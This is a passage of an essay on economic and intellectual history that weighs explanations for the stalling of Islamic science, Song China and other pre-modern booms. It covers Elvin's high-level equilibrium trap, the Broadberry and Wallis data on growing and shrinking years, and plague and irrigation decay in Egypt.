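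Shank (2009), a historian of medieval science, praises much of the book in which Saliba made this case but doubts that astronomy can represent all of science. Al-Ghazali allowed astronomy but distrusted natural philosophy, the study of why things in nature behave as they do. A religious establishment could therefore have encouraged astronomy while stifling natural philosophy. Shank adds that A. I. Sabra, the best-known academic defender of the view that science declined, already knew about the later astronomy when he wrote.

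The German historian Sonja Brentjes argues that madrasas had no uniform curriculum and were not the only places of learning, according to Traversing Tradition's *Sonja Brentjes on the Post-Classical Sciences* (2026), a review of one of her books. Biographers praised leading religious scholars for mastering the rational sciences too. Scholars needed arithmetic to divide inheritances, and mosque timekeepers often taught several sciences. She attributes the persecution of the philosopher al-Amidi, a standard example of religious intolerance, mainly to political rivalry. In a comment on the website Qantara, Brentjes denies that madrasas stopped science after 1100 and names Omar Khayyam among the scholars paid by the Seljuk sultans, whom historians traditionally credit with starting the Sunni Revival.

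Brentjes accepts that some fields shrank in some regions, but she objects to a single story of decline for every science from Spain to India. The reviewer is not fully persuaded. He writes that scientific books in a ruler's library show that somebody collected them, but reveal little about whether anybody was adding to the knowledge in them.

Another objection is that later politics shaped the whole story of a golden age followed by stagnation. *Narratives of Science, Old and New*, the historian Justin Stearns's introduction to his book *Revealed Sciences* (2021), traces how colonial officials used this story to justify European rule and Muslim reformers used it to demand a break with the recent past. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the story, but complaints of scientific decline are older than colonial rule. In 1377 the historian Ibn Khaldun wrote, in a passage that Solomon quotes,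 that scientific activity in the western Islamic world had disappeared "save for a few remnants", which orthodox scholars controlled. Brentjes replies that another biographer recorded many scholars from that region who knew these sciences well.

### How far to trust the counts

Chaney and his critics can both be right about the facts, because a region's best astronomer can appear in a century when the region produces far fewer scientists. Ibn al-Shatir counts as one scientist in the data, the same as a minor physician.

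Chaney uses shares because he doesn't know how many books have been lost. If a fire destroys half of a city's books at random, the total halves but the share on science stays about the same. A share can also fall because other subjects grew, for example if madrasas added many lawyers, but the number of authors in his sample fell after the 1000s. Multiplying the shares by the total number of authors gives about 210 scientists who died in the 900s, 160 in the 1200s and between 40 and 47 in the 1400s.

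But with so few scientists, the result is sensitive to gaps in the record. If the sources miss 50 scientists who died in the 1400s, adding them would raise the share from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent, about the level of the 800s. A gap of that size is plausible, because Chaney's sample probably lacks more than half of all authors and libraries hold many later manuscripts that nobody has edited. For such gaps to support the critics, though, the later scientists would have to be missing more often than the lawyers and poets of their own time, and earlier scientists would have to be easier to find. Western scholars could have caused this pattern by studying the golden age and ignoring what followed.

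Chaney's best argument is his reply to this objection. To check whether Western taste distorted the modern library catalogues, he uses biographical dictionaries that Muslim scholars wrote centuries ago, which it could not have affected. In both the catalogues and the dictionaries, the share of scientists in the 1400s was about 30 per cent of its level before 1000, and the fall becomes statistically significant earlier in the dictionaries. The dictionaries had their own biases, since many compilers were religious scholars, but some compilers wrote before the decline that appears in later compilers' entries.

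Another problem is deciding who counts as a scientist. Attar, reviewing another of Brentjes's books, says historians should avoid the modern prejudice against counting the occult sciences as science. A biographer might also describe a man as a judge and leave out his astronomy. Chaney checked for this by looking at the scientists alone. About 7 per cent of those who died before 1100 also had religious authority, compared with about 60 per cent in the 1400s, so the sources did record people who were both. He takes the increase as a sign that science was increasingly confined to approved purposes. Brentjes and Saliba could take it as evidence that religious scholars welcomed science, and the figures don't show which reading is right.

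The growth in commentaries is also hard to interpret. In a seventeenth-century Ottoman catalogue, they make up under 10 per cent of works by authors who died before 1000, but over 30 per cent for the fifteenth century. Chaney treats them as a sign that scholars were repeating approved knowledge. Saliba holds that commentaries were where scholars published new ideas, and Shank agrees, comparing them to today's specialist journals. Settling the disagreement would require reading a large sample and recording how many contain anything new.

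Solomon counted 17,262 manuscript titles from 2,663 libraries and the same Ottoman catalogue that Chaney used, so his study is only partly independent of Chaney's. He also finds that the share of scientific works fell in the eleventh and twelfth centuries as titles that indicate a madrasa education became more common. But he thinks religious scholars absorbed science and were not hostile to it. In his view, they kept what was useful to religion, such as trigonometry, and dropped much of the rest, which eventually limited what science could become.

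Solomon's version explains both why the astronomy was so good and why the share of scientists fell, without assuming that anyone meant to suppress science. Chaney's figures are strong evidence that scholarly careers moved towards religion, but weaker evidence of such intent. If the shift in careers caused the decline, scientists could not easily have escaped it by moving to a rival state, because any ruler could found a madrasa and most Sunni rulers wanted to.

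### Examinations and the unified state in China

China had no clergy with comparable power, so the argument there is about the state. From around 600 the emperors chose some of their officials by written examination, and the Song greatly expanded the system. Candidates spent years memorising the Confucian classics, because an official post brought income and status to a whole family. Lin's model of trial and error left open why Chinese inventors did not turn to experiment. He argues that the examinations drew the most able people away from the mathematics and experiments that modern science needed.

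Yasheng Huang, a political economist at MIT, argues in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) that besides wasting talent, the examinations also taught ambitious men to think alike and left few educated people outside the state who might have disagreed with it. By his count of historical inventions, China was most creative in the centuries of division between the Han and Sui dynasties (220–581), before the examinations began.

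The obvious objection to blaming the examinations is that the Song boom came while they were expanding. Printing and gunpowder also date from the Tang (618–907), when China was largely united and already held examinations. Shen Kuo, whose book is the source for Bi Sheng's movable type, was an examination graduate. Huang's count, like Chaney's, can include only what surviving texts record. A defender could answer that the examinations became more harmful later. In the early fourteenth century the Mongol court made one school's reading of the classics the official standard, and under the Ming candidates had to write in a rigid form. This would fit the timing of a stall after the Song, but it would make the content of the examinations the cause, not their existence.

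In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini argue that Chinese people cooperated mainly through clans, groups of families with a common male ancestor, while Europeans formed corporations of unrelated people such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns. The Chinese state could rule cheaply through the clans, which paid for promising boys to study for the examinations. European rulers had to bargain with corporations that had their own money and rules and could sometimes shelter people with unwelcome ideas.

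Corporations could also resist new ideas. Guilds fought new machines, including the ribbon loom, and universities went on teaching Aristotle long after his critics had better arguments. So the advantage of corporations must have come from their number and variety. This is the argument about rival states applied within a country.

Of the explanations for China's stall, political unity fits the timing best. The Song had to compete with strong neighbours, first the Khitan and Tangut states and then the Jurchen. The Mongols ended that rivalry in 1279, and China was mostly united from then until 1911. But the examinations were also stricter and the clans strongest in those later centuries, so we cannot tell from China's history alone which of these mattered. The Islamic world had many states and still lost most of its scientists, which suggests that political division is not enough to prevent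 a stall.

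## The view that cheap labour and scarce land removed the reward for machines

Mark Elvin, a British historian of China, argued in a 1972 essay and again in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) that people in late imperial China stopped inventing machines because machines no longer paid. In his account, farmers had become so skilled and so numerous that labour was cheap and little was left over once everybody had eaten. Unlike political explanations, this one doesn't depend on anybody wanting to keep new ideas out.

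He called this state a "high-level equilibrium trap". Nelson (1956) had described a low-level trap, in which poor countries have considerable slack, meaning they could produce more just by using their existing resources better. In Elvin's account, China had no such slack left. *The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, a critical essay on the theory, quotes his description of a situation "to which most of the usual criteria of 'backwardness' do not apply".

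### Elvin's diagram

Elvin drew a graph of the harvest from a fixed area of land against the amount of labour used on it. A straight line from the origin shows how much food the workers need, since twice as many people need twice as much. Above it he drew a series of curves, one for each "practice", meaning a particular mix of the tools, fertilisers and methods that farmers already knew. The curves flatten because the tenth worker on a field adds less than the fifth. The gap between a curve and the straight line is the surplus, which falls to zero where they cross.

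When farmers find a better mix of methods, they move to a higher curve, and the population grows until it reaches the point where that curve crosses the food line. The highest curve shows the best that pre-modern techniques can achieve, and the trap is the point where it crosses the food line.

An invented valley makes the steps easier to follow. Each person there needs 3 sacks of rice a year, and the harvest depends on the number of people, *N*, and on the quality of their methods, *a*:

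$$\text{harvest} = a\sqrt{N}$$

At first *a* is 30. Then farmers learn to combine their methods better, and *a* rises to 36.

| Stage | People | Harvest (sacks) | Sacks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |
| Better methods, same population | 100 | 360 | 3.6 |
| Better methods, larger population | 144 | 432 | 3.0 |

Farming has improved by a fifth and the valley has 44 per cent more people, but nobody eats any better. If 36 is the highest value that pre-modern farming allows, the valley is in the trap.

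The population growth in this example follows Malthus, who argued that food supply affects marriages as well as deaths. Couples marry earlier when food is plentiful and later when it runs short. Income can stay above subsistence only while technique improves faster than the population grows. According to Lin, supporters of the theory add that Chinese families wanted male heirs so badly that they married early and had many children even as conditions got worse. In England, by contrast, late marriage may have kept the population below the most the land could feed, which left a surplus to invest.

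### When a machine pays

Crowding also makes labour cheap. In the valley of 144 people, one more worker would add about 1.5 sacks a year, half of what he eats, so nobody would pay much to hire him. Materials become more expensive because timber, charcoal and fodder for draught animals all compete with rice for land.

CORE Econ's *Technology, population, and growth*, a textbook unit, makes the general point that wages, the cost of machinery and other prices all matter when people choose a technique. Take an invented machine that costs 30 units of silver a year and saves 100 days of work. It pays only if a day's wage exceeds 0.3 units:

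- In a country where the wage is 0.5, the owner saves 50 units in wages and comes out 20 ahead.
- In a country where the wage is 0.2, he saves 20 and loses 10, even if the engineers there are just as good.

If scarce iron and timber raise the machine's cost to 45, the wage has to exceed 0.45 before the machine is worth buying. The economic historian Robert Allen explains Britain's Industrial Revolution with the same arithmetic. He argues that machines that burned coal and saved labour became profitable there first because wages were high and coal was cheap. AI could recreate the imbalance of cheap labour and scarce materials in research, where machine labour would be plentiful and computing power scarce.

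Peasant households made it even harder for machines to compete. An employer can dismiss a worker who adds too little, but a family has to feed its members anyway, so it keeps them spinning as long as the yarn earns anything. Peasant families could therefore sell cloth for less than a workshop that paid a living wage. Elvin also thought China's cotton markets worked too well, because a merchant who wanted higher profits could buy from more villages, so the people with money rarely learned how cloth was made.

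Elvin also gives the example of transport in China, where by the early twentieth century boats could carry most goods more cheaply than railways on comparable routes. Boats had little room left for improvement, unlike railways, but shippers compare current prices. If the invented machine got a tenth cheaper with each year of use, it would start to pay in the low-wage country in the fifth year, after its owner had lost about 23 units. Nobody will accept those losses if competitors can then copy the result for nothing.

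Yet Britain overcame the same obstacle. *The High-level Equilibrium Trap* also reports that canals carried freight between Liverpool and Manchester more cheaply than the railway did for half a century after the line opened. The railway survived, partly because passengers would pay for speed.

### Does the trap explain the missing inventions?

Elvin's graph assumes that the available techniques never change, so it cannot explain why nobody invented new ones. A better seed or an efficient pump would lift the highest curve, and the graph gives no reason why such an invention would be less likely at the trap than before it. *The High-level Equilibrium Trap* redraws the graph with a series of ceilings, one for each new technology. New technology is often worse at first than a refined old method, so farmers who adopt it take a temporary loss, which they can survive only while they still have a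 surplus. Population growth even helps at that stage, because it raises food prices and rewards anyone who can grow more.

Elvin's theory describes a real trap only if nobody has anything left to invest at the crossing point, which is doubtful. The economist Kang Chao, who otherwise developed Elvin's theory, objected that a population could reach that point only if everyone shared the harvest equally. If employers instead stop hiring when an extra worker adds no more than he eats, population growth stops much earlier. In the invented valley it would stop at 36 people, who harvest 216 sacks and eat 108.

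The evidence for a surplus in China comes mostly from the twentieth century. Lin cites an estimate that 31.2 per cent of China's net domestic product in 1933 was left over after essential consumption. Between 1953 and 1957, when farming was still mostly traditional, the socialist government invested 24.2 per cent of national income, about twice what some economists considered necessary for lasting growth. It did so partly by making peasants sell grain at low prices, so the figure shows that a surplus existed but not that landlords or merchants would have invested it.

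Elvin could reply that he was more concerned with customers than investors. In 1972 he wrote that population growth reduced the surplus "available for generating demand above the level of subsistence". Landlords who take 30 per cent of the harvest may have plenty to invest, but the peasants who might have bought cheap factory cloth still have no money for it. The surplus estimates therefore don't refute this version of the theory.

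Lin's broader objection is that people always want better techniques, and scarcity only changes which kind. Where land is expensive and labour is cheap, inventors should look for ways to get more from each field. Elvin lists new fertilisers and food plants that Chinese farmers adopted after the Song, but he thought this kind of progress was running out, and that only inputs from "a fairly advanced stage of an industrial-scientific revolution" could have saved Chinese farming from diminishing returns. Elvin's theory therefore depends on Mokyr's. Cheap labour pushed inventors towards improving yields, but they could not get much further without soil science or chemistry.

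### Land and fuel as the limits

Kenneth Pomeranz moved the emphasis from wages to land in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He belongs to a group of historians that Vries (2013), in *Escaping poverty*, calls the California School. They hold that the most advanced parts of Asia were at least as rich as western Europe just before industrialisation.

Pomeranz argues that in the eighteenth century England and the Yangzi delta, the region around Suzhou and Hangzhou, were both running short of land for food, fuel, fibre and building timber. The delta traded cloth for rice and timber from provinces upriver. As those provinces' populations grew, they needed more of their own rice and wove more of their own cloth, so they had less to sell. England escaped the shortage because coal replaced firewood and slave plantations in the Americas supplied cotton and sugar. Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's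 American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the country's crop and grazing land.

His version doesn't require starvation wages or a lack of inventive people, but it does require that the two regions had similar economies until late, which critics dispute. *England's Divergence from China's Yangzi Delta*, by Robert Brenner and Christopher Isett, argues that English tenant farmers had to compete for their leases, which pushed them to cut costs, while delta peasants kept their own plots, divided them among their sons and put in more labour. A chart in Merchants and Mechanics' *The Great Divergence* (2018) shows little trend in income per person in either the delta or the leading part of Europe until about 1650. The gap that followed came from both growth in Europe and economic collapse in the delta.

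Wage records also support the critics. Allen and four colleagues found that eighteenth-century building workers in Chinese cities lived about as well as those in the poorer parts of Europe, but far worse than those in London or Amsterdam. This supports Elvin's claim that labour was cheap, at least by the eighteenth century.

### The trap and the fourteenth century

This view does not easily explain the end of the Song boom, which came centuries before the usual date for blocked progress. *Technology innovation in Chinese agriculture* (2009) gives that date as the late Ming and early Qing, around the seventeenth century. Elvin gave a very wide range, writing that the equilibrium "became established in China between the fourteenth and the eighteenth centuries". He explained the fourteenth-century slowdown by other causes: settlers had filled the empty land of the south, overseas trade shrank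 under the Ming, and philosophers turned from investigating nature to introspection.

Lin tests the early date with land figures Chao himself compiled. A *mu* is roughly a sixth of an acre. The land surveys and population figures are within about 40 years of each other.

| Year | People (millions) | Farmland per person (*mu*) |
|---|---|---|
| 961 | 32 | 7.96 |
| 1109 | 121 | 5.50 |
| 1391 | 60 | 8.70 |
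| 1592 | 200 | 3.96 |
| 1657 | 72 | 7.92 |
| 1776 | 268 | 3.30 |
| 1848 | 426 | 2.70 |

War and disease had halved the population by 1391, so each person had more land than under the Song. Labour should have been more expensive and machines more worthwhile, yet few new labour-saving farm tools appeared after the twelfth century. The figures are rough because early Ming officials probably missed many people. But the true population would have had to be about 95 million, rather than 60 million, for land per person to be as low as in 1109.

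Lin also doubts that labour was plentiful all year. In a survey from the 1920s, Chinese farmers averaged only a month and a half a year without field work, most of it in the northern winter. Southern farmers had to harvest the first crop and plant the second at the same time, so a village with idle workers in January could be short of them in July, when a machine would be most useful. This weakens the cheap-labour argument more for farming than for cotton spinning, which families could do in the slack months.

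Some historians doubt that innovation stalled in the fourteenth century. Li (2024), in *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?*, points out that a turning point needs a revolution before it and stagnation after it, and questions both. He studied Jiangnan, China's richest region, which covers most of the Yangzi delta.

Li finds neither severe overcrowding nor mass death in Jiangnan in these two centuries, though historians have usually pictured one or the other. The Mongols conquered the region with relatively little bloodshed, and droughts and floods were less frequent than before or afterwards. He uses records for three prefectures to estimate Jiangnan's population at about 8 million towards the end of the Song, 10 million soon after the Mongol conquest and 9 million when the Ming dynasty began. The number of farm workers hardly changed. He also argues that later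 population growth slowed mainly because families limited births, not because famine and disease killed people. If he is right, population growth did not automatically absorb every gain in output, contrary to the assumption behind Elvin's graph.

Li's population estimates are stronger evidence against the trap than against Elvin's turning point. A rise of about a tenth in two centuries is too small to have made expensive labour cheap. But Elvin's turning point was about invention, which could have continued or stopped while the population was stable. He thought that new techniques drove growth before the turning point and were almost absent afterwards. *Rice, Technology, and History* describes late imperial China's economic performance as impressive and sustained, and reports that its exports drew in three-quarters of the world's silver between 1500 and 1800. This fits Elvin's view, since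 he called the period one of "economic development without technological change".

The trap therefore fits the years after 1650 much better than the end of the Song boom. Land per person fell by two-thirds between 1657 and 1848, and incomes in the delta fell too. Cheap labour may explain why the Chinese did not start another burst of invention under the Qing, but something else must have ended the Song one.

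### Italy's high wages

Italy poses the opposite problem for the theory. Wages there were high after the Black Death, so under the theory Italians should have built machines to replace labour. To some extent they did, and their water-powered silk mills replaced a great deal of hand work, but no general wave of mechanisation followed. The Dutch also had high wages, and their boom stalled too.

High wages make a labour-saving machine profitable only if somebody can design it. Until then they just raise producers' costs, and customers can turn to cheaper producers elsewhere, as many of Italy's customers did.

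High wages may not mean that labour is expensive. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argued in 2014 that English workers earned more than French ones largely because they were better fed and more skilled, and so did more in a day. Suppose workers in the high-wage country do the job twice as fast. The machine in the example then replaces only 50 of their days. This saves 25 units in wages, but the machine still costs 30.

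## The view that conquest and plague ended growth

Thin knowledge, hostile authorities and cheap labour would have held growth back even in peaceful times. Another explanation is that conquest and plague ended it. The Jurchen conquered north China in 1127, a Mongol army sacked Baghdad in 1258, the Black Death reached the Mediterranean in 1347, and plague struck northern Italy in 1629–30. On this view, each economy still had room to grow, but its people could not replace what armies and epidemics had destroyed.

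This view is plausible because pre-modern growth was so slow. Suppose a war wrecks enough canals, ships and workshops to cut income per person by a quarter. If income then grows by 2 per cent a year, it recovers in 15 years. At 0.3 per cent a year, a respectable pace before 1700, recovery takes 96 years, and another war or epidemic will probably come first.

### Growing and shrinking

The best evidence comes from the annual income series that Broadberry helped to build. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, separate the years in which income per person rose from the years in which it fell. The average growth rate over a long period, *g*, is then

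$$g = f_{+}\,g_{+} + f_{-}\,g_{-}$$

Here *f*₊ is the share of years in which income grew, and *g*₊ is the average rate in those years (the "growing rate"). *f*₋ is the share of years in which income fell, and *g*₋ is the average rate in those years (the "shrinking rate"), a negative number. The two shares add up to one. So a country can do better in the long run by growing faster in good years, losing less in bad years, or having fewer bad years.

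Their figures for eighteenth-century Britain are:

| | 1700–1750 | 1750–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years with growth | 52% | 54% |
| Growing rate | 2.85% | 2.47% |
| Share of years with shrinking | 48% | 46% |
| Shrinking rate | −2.78% | −1.98% |

In the first half-century, the good years added 0.52 × 2.85 = 1.48 points and the bad years took away 0.48 × 2.78 = 1.33, leaving average growth of 0.15 per cent a year. In the second, the good years added 1.33 points and the bad years took away 0.91, leaving 0.42, or 0.43 if calculated from unrounded figures. Over fifty years, people become about 8 per cent richer at the first rate and about 24 per cent richer at the second.

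So Britain's average growth rose in the age of the spinning jenny and Watt's steam engine because its bad years became much milder, even though its good years were worse than before. If only the good years had changed, average growth would have dropped to almost nothing.

Other countries show the same pattern. Until 1800, the economies of Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain each shrank in roughly half of all years. In the nineteenth century they shrank in about a third. Since 1950, 18 rich countries have shrunk in one year in eight, and milder and rarer shrinking accounts for 79 per cent of the improvement in their growth since 1820–70. Today's poorest countries grow faster than the richest in years of growth, but they shrink in 37 per cent of years, compared with 16 per cent for the richest.

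In Italy and Spain, booms lasting a decade or more usually ended in reversals, and income per person had no upward trend before the nineteenth century. An earlier version, Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, counts every run of at least three years of growth, or of shrinking, between 1348 and 1870:

| | Runs of growth | Runs of shrinking |
|---|---|---|
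| Britain | 35 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 17 |
| Italy | 40 | 29 |
| Spain | 34 | 25 |

Italy's economy had more upswings than Britain's. On this evidence, Britain and the Netherlands overtook southern Europe because they lost less of what they gained. Broadberry and Wallis conclude that historians of the Industrial Revolution have been explaining the wrong thing. We need to know why Britain's economy stopped shrinking after periods of growth, not only why Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, which Song ironmasters had done seven hundred years earlier.

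### Were the bad years wars and plagues?

Wars and epidemics cannot explain why an economy shrank in half of all years. Most of those years probably just had bad harvests, since British farm output often fell by 10 or 20 per cent in a single year. A long decline caused by population growth would also count as shrinking. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that reversals mattered, but it doesn't show that conquest and plague caused them.

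The British figures are also weaker evidence about invention than they seem. Broadberry and Wallis argue that better technology cannot be the main reason for the improvement, because technical progress that raised growth equally in every year would have raised the growing rate, which instead fell. That holds if the yearly swings in growth stayed the same size, but smaller swings can lower the growing rate even when average growth rises. Suppose that British growth followed a bell curve, with an average of 0.15 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points in 1700–1750, and an average of 0.43 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.8 points in 1750–1800. The growing rate then falls from 2.85 to 2.40 per cent and the shrinking rate from 2.74 to 2.08, very close to the actual figures. So steadier harvests, together with something else that raised average growth, perhaps technology,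 could also explain the British figures.

Their second argument against technology as the explanation is based on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour, capital and schooling do not explain. Its growth rose from 0.05 per cent a year in 1760–1780 to 0.35 per cent in 1831–1873, only a sixth of the rise in output growth. But that rise of 0.3 percentage points is about as large as the whole improvement in income growth between the two halves of the eighteenth century, though it took longer.

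The estimates are also less stable than their two decimal places suggest. In the 2017 version, Britain's growing rate for 1700–1750 was 4.76 per cent and its shrinking rate 4.31, so growth in good years appeared to slow by 2.3 percentage points. The revised estimates put the slowdown at 0.4 points.

The Dutch case is harder to explain with this theory. Between 1540 and 1620, Dutch total factor productivity grew by 0.64 per cent a year, faster than Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. It then fell by about 1 per cent a year until 1665, erasing nearly all of the gain. Output hardly fell, because the Dutch kept adding capital, workers and schooling. Income per person dropped by about a fifth in the late seventeenth century and recovered in the eighteenth.

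Resilience can explain why Holland stalled without falling back and so overtook Italy. But Britain, unlike Holland, kept raising its productivity, and Mokyr's explanation that science continued to supply new techniques fits that difference better.

### Baghdad before and after 1258

Hulagu, a grandson of Genghis Khan, took Baghdad in February 1258 after a short siege. His troops killed the caliph and much of the population, though the chroniclers' death tolls vary too widely to use. If any single event ended the prosperity of the Islamic world, the sack of Baghdad would be the obvious candidate.

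But incomes in Iraq had been falling for centuries. Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014), in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, collected the wages of unskilled labourers in Baghdad and Cairo and worked out how many "bare-bones baskets" those wages could buy. A basket is the cheapest set of goods that could adequately support a family of four, mostly wheat, with some beans, oil, linen and a little meat. A Baghdad labourer could buy 1.90 baskets around 760, 1.65 around 1060 and 1.55 around 1220. Pamuk and Shatzmiller also estimate that income per person fell by more than a quarter before the Mongols arrived, from 890–990 dollars to 640–720 dollars in 1990 prices.

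These figures rest on fewer than a dozen wage records from before the year 1000 and fewer than a dozen from after it. To estimate incomes from wages, Pamuk and Shatzmiller had to guess how far the average person's income exceeded a labourer's, and they assumed a smaller gap in 1220. That assumption accounts for more than a third of the fall in income, but wages alone fell by 18 per cent.

They think the cause was the population's recovery from an earlier plague. The Justinian Plague broke out in 541 and kept returning until the middle of the eighth century. Alfani and Murphy estimate in *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World* that it killed between a quarter and half of the people in affected regions. The survivors had more land each and earned more. They spent the extra income on meat, better cloth, spices and books, which encouraged farmers in Iraq to grow new crops such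 as sugar cane and cotton, and craftsmen to specialise. As the population recovered, wages fell again.

If they are right, a plague helped to start this efflorescence. They admit that parts of the argument are speculative, and one of their findings counts against it. Labour was scarcer and wages were higher in Egypt than in Iraq during the eighth and ninth centuries, yet Iraq had the boom. Iraq was also the seat of the caliphate and attracted migrants from Arabia and elsewhere, which must have mattered as well.

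Pamuk and Shatzmiller also doubt that the Mongol invasions had as much long-term effect as people usually assume. Chaney's finding that science was declining in the east before the Mongols came supports this view, and so does Hulagu's funding of the observatory at Maragha. But Pamuk and Shatzmiller found no Iraqi wages from after 1258, so their evidence can show that the decline began before the sack of Baghdad that year, but not how much worse the sack made it. The effect could have been large, because farming in Iraq depended on canals, which armies could ruin quickly. In 937, for example, the commander Ibn Ra'iq cut the Nahrawan canal to delay a rival's troops.

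### The Black Death in Egypt

The evidence from Egypt is better. The Black Death arrived at Alexandria in 1347 and killed between a quarter and a third of Egyptians. *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch 2014) cites a count of 28 outbreaks between 1349 and 1517. Cairo lost about 90,000 people in 1430 and another 70,000 in 1460.

Figures for the countryside are scarcer, so Borsch took the rise and fall of daily deaths in Cairo and scaled it down for smaller towns. In Minuf, a Delta town where 140 people a day were dying at the peak of the 1407 outbreak, this method gives 4,652 deaths, compared with a reported total of 4,400. He thinks it realistic that rural Egypt lost more than 40 per cent of its people between 1347 and 1517.

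With so many workers dead, the survivors should have become richer, and at first they did. Pamuk and Shatzmiller's wage and price data imply that a Cairo labourer's daily pay bought about 7 kilograms of wheat in 1323 and 9 in 1385. By 1430 it bought only 5.6, less than before the plague, although the population was still shrinking. His money wage had hardly changed, but wheat cost about 50% more.

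Borsch's explanation is that plague ruined the irrigation system. The Nile rose by about seven metres each year. Canals carried the flood into huge basins walled by earth dikes, where the water stood for about six weeks, soaking the soil and depositing fertile silt. Farmers then drained the basins and sowed winter crops.

The flood also damaged the system every year. Silt built up in the canals, often by half a metre to a metre and a half, and men had to dig it out each spring. They also had to rebuild the dikes where they had cut them to let water in and out. Fifteenth-century writers put the workforce for the main canals and dikes alone at 120,000 men, and nineteenth-century engineers reported similar numbers. Villages maintained their own smaller channels.

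The amount of digging depended on the length of the canals, not on how many people lived beside them. Suppose a district has 1,000 workers and its canals need 200 of them every spring. If plague kills 400, the canals still need 200, so one worker in three has to dig instead of one in five. If the district still sends only one in five, just 120 workers dig and the canals begin to silt up. Less water reaches the fields, harvests fall, some of the survivors leave, and the next spring there are even fewer workers to dig.

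Borsch (2000) found support for this in fifteenth-century records of the Nile, which show floods higher than any before, while chroniclers were complaining about ruined farmland. He argues that the river was high because the neglected canals no longer drew off enough water. Heavier rain in Ethiopia would also have raised the Nile, so the readings are only indirect evidence, but his theory explains why high floods coincided with poor harvests.

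England had no such system to maintain. Rain watered its fields, so when the plague left too few people to farm all the land, the survivors could abandon the worst of it and keep sheep or cattle on some of the rest.

### Why some regions kept their gains

The Black Death is useful for testing explanations because it came from outside. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a review of the research, treats it as a shock that European economies did not bring on themselves, and finds that the rise in incomes afterwards lasted in only some parts of the continent. The 2017 paper by Broadberry and Wallis gives the average yearly change in income per person, in per cent:

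| | Britain | Netherlands | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1348–1400 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| 1400–1450 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1450–1500 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1500–1550 | −0.05 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1550–1600 | 0.04 | 0.78 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

British incomes rose by nearly 40 per cent in the half-century after the plague, and in 1600 they were still within about 2 per cent of that level. Italian incomes were about a fifth higher by 1450, but by 1600 they had fallen slightly below their pre-plague level. The plague never raised Spanish incomes. Spain was a thinly settled frontier country, and Broadberry and Wallis cite research arguing that the deaths there broke up trading networks and left the survivors more isolated. Fewer people meant more land each, but also fewer customers and less specialisation.

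Italy fits Malthus's theory, since its incomes fell once its population began to grow again in the mid-fifteenth century. Britain does not, because incomes there stayed level while England's population roughly doubled between 1450 and 1600. Output must therefore have roughly doubled too, and the next improvement started from a higher base. Broadberry finds that Europe's richest region pulled ahead of China's only in the eighteenth century, but he traces the process to the fourteenth, when economic contractions began to become rarer and milder. *The Black Death and the origins of the ‘Great Divergence’ across Europe, 1300–1600* (Pamuk, 2007) links the wage gains to lasting changes in family size, farming, manufacturing and trade.

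Broadberry and Wallis reject most of the obvious explanations for why shrinking declined. The fall in farming's share of the economy explains little. If medieval Britain had had its 1841 mix of farming, industry and services, its output would have grown by 0.18 per cent a year instead of 0.16. Slower population growth cannot explain the decline either, because England's population grew fastest just as modern economic growth began. They conclude that the ultimate cause was better institutions, the rules by which people govern themselves and do business, which made politics more stable.

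Their evidence for this is mostly modern. In 18 rich countries between 1875 and 2015, 2 per cent of new governments took office through a coup or some other breach of the rules, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. But wealth can also make governments more stable. And when they sort the world's countries into eight groups by income, governments are generally more stable in the richer groups, but economies shrink about equally often from the third group to the seventh. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how political stability produces economic stability.

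Luck is another possible explanation. Britain was at war for much of the eighteenth century, and according to the 2017 paper, modern growth often began while wars were becoming more intense. But Britain fought mostly abroad. Its incomes fell in 1600–1650, when it had a civil war, and Dutch incomes fell in 1650–1700, when a French army overran much of the country. Whether a country fights at home may matter more than how often it fights, and Britain may have avoided war at home because of the English Channel rather than its institutions.

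The Channel did not keep out the plague, though, so comparing Egypt with England is a better test of institutions. Burke's review of Borsch's earlier book, *The Black Death in Egypt and England*, quotes the claim that Egypt's "centralized and urban landholding system" could not adapt to the loss of people, while England's local and rural one had recovered by 1500. The Mamluks, the military caste that ruled Egypt, gave their officers the revenue of estates that they could not pass on to their sons. The inspectors of the main dikes changed every year. An officer who might lose his estate next year had little reason to spend money on a canal that would silt up slowly, whereas an English lord expected his family to keep the land and had to offer good terms to the remaining tenants.

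This is persuasive, but Egypt differed from England in both its river and its landlords, so comparing the two countries cannot separate their effects. Religion seems less important than either. Ottoman Istanbul also had a Muslim government, yet wages there were still high at the end of the fifteenth century and fell only as the population grew in the sixteenth, much as they did in southern Europe.

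Syria would be the best test of whether canals or landlords caused Egypt's losses. The Mamluks ruled it too, with the same system of landholding, but many of its farmers relied on rain. If Syrian incomes held up after the plague, the canals caused Egypt's losses, and if they collapsed, the landlords probably did. Plague returned to Syria and Palestine at least 16 times between 1363 and 1513, but according to Pamuk and Shatzmiller there are no reliable estimates even of how many people died.

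## Why Song China's iron and coal output fell

Iron is the best industry for comparing the four explanations in China because it boomed in the eleventh century, its tax records and furnace ruins survive, and most historians agree that its output later fell substantially. They disagree about how much iron the Song produced, when output fell and whether the rest of the economy declined too.

### Furnaces, coal and coke

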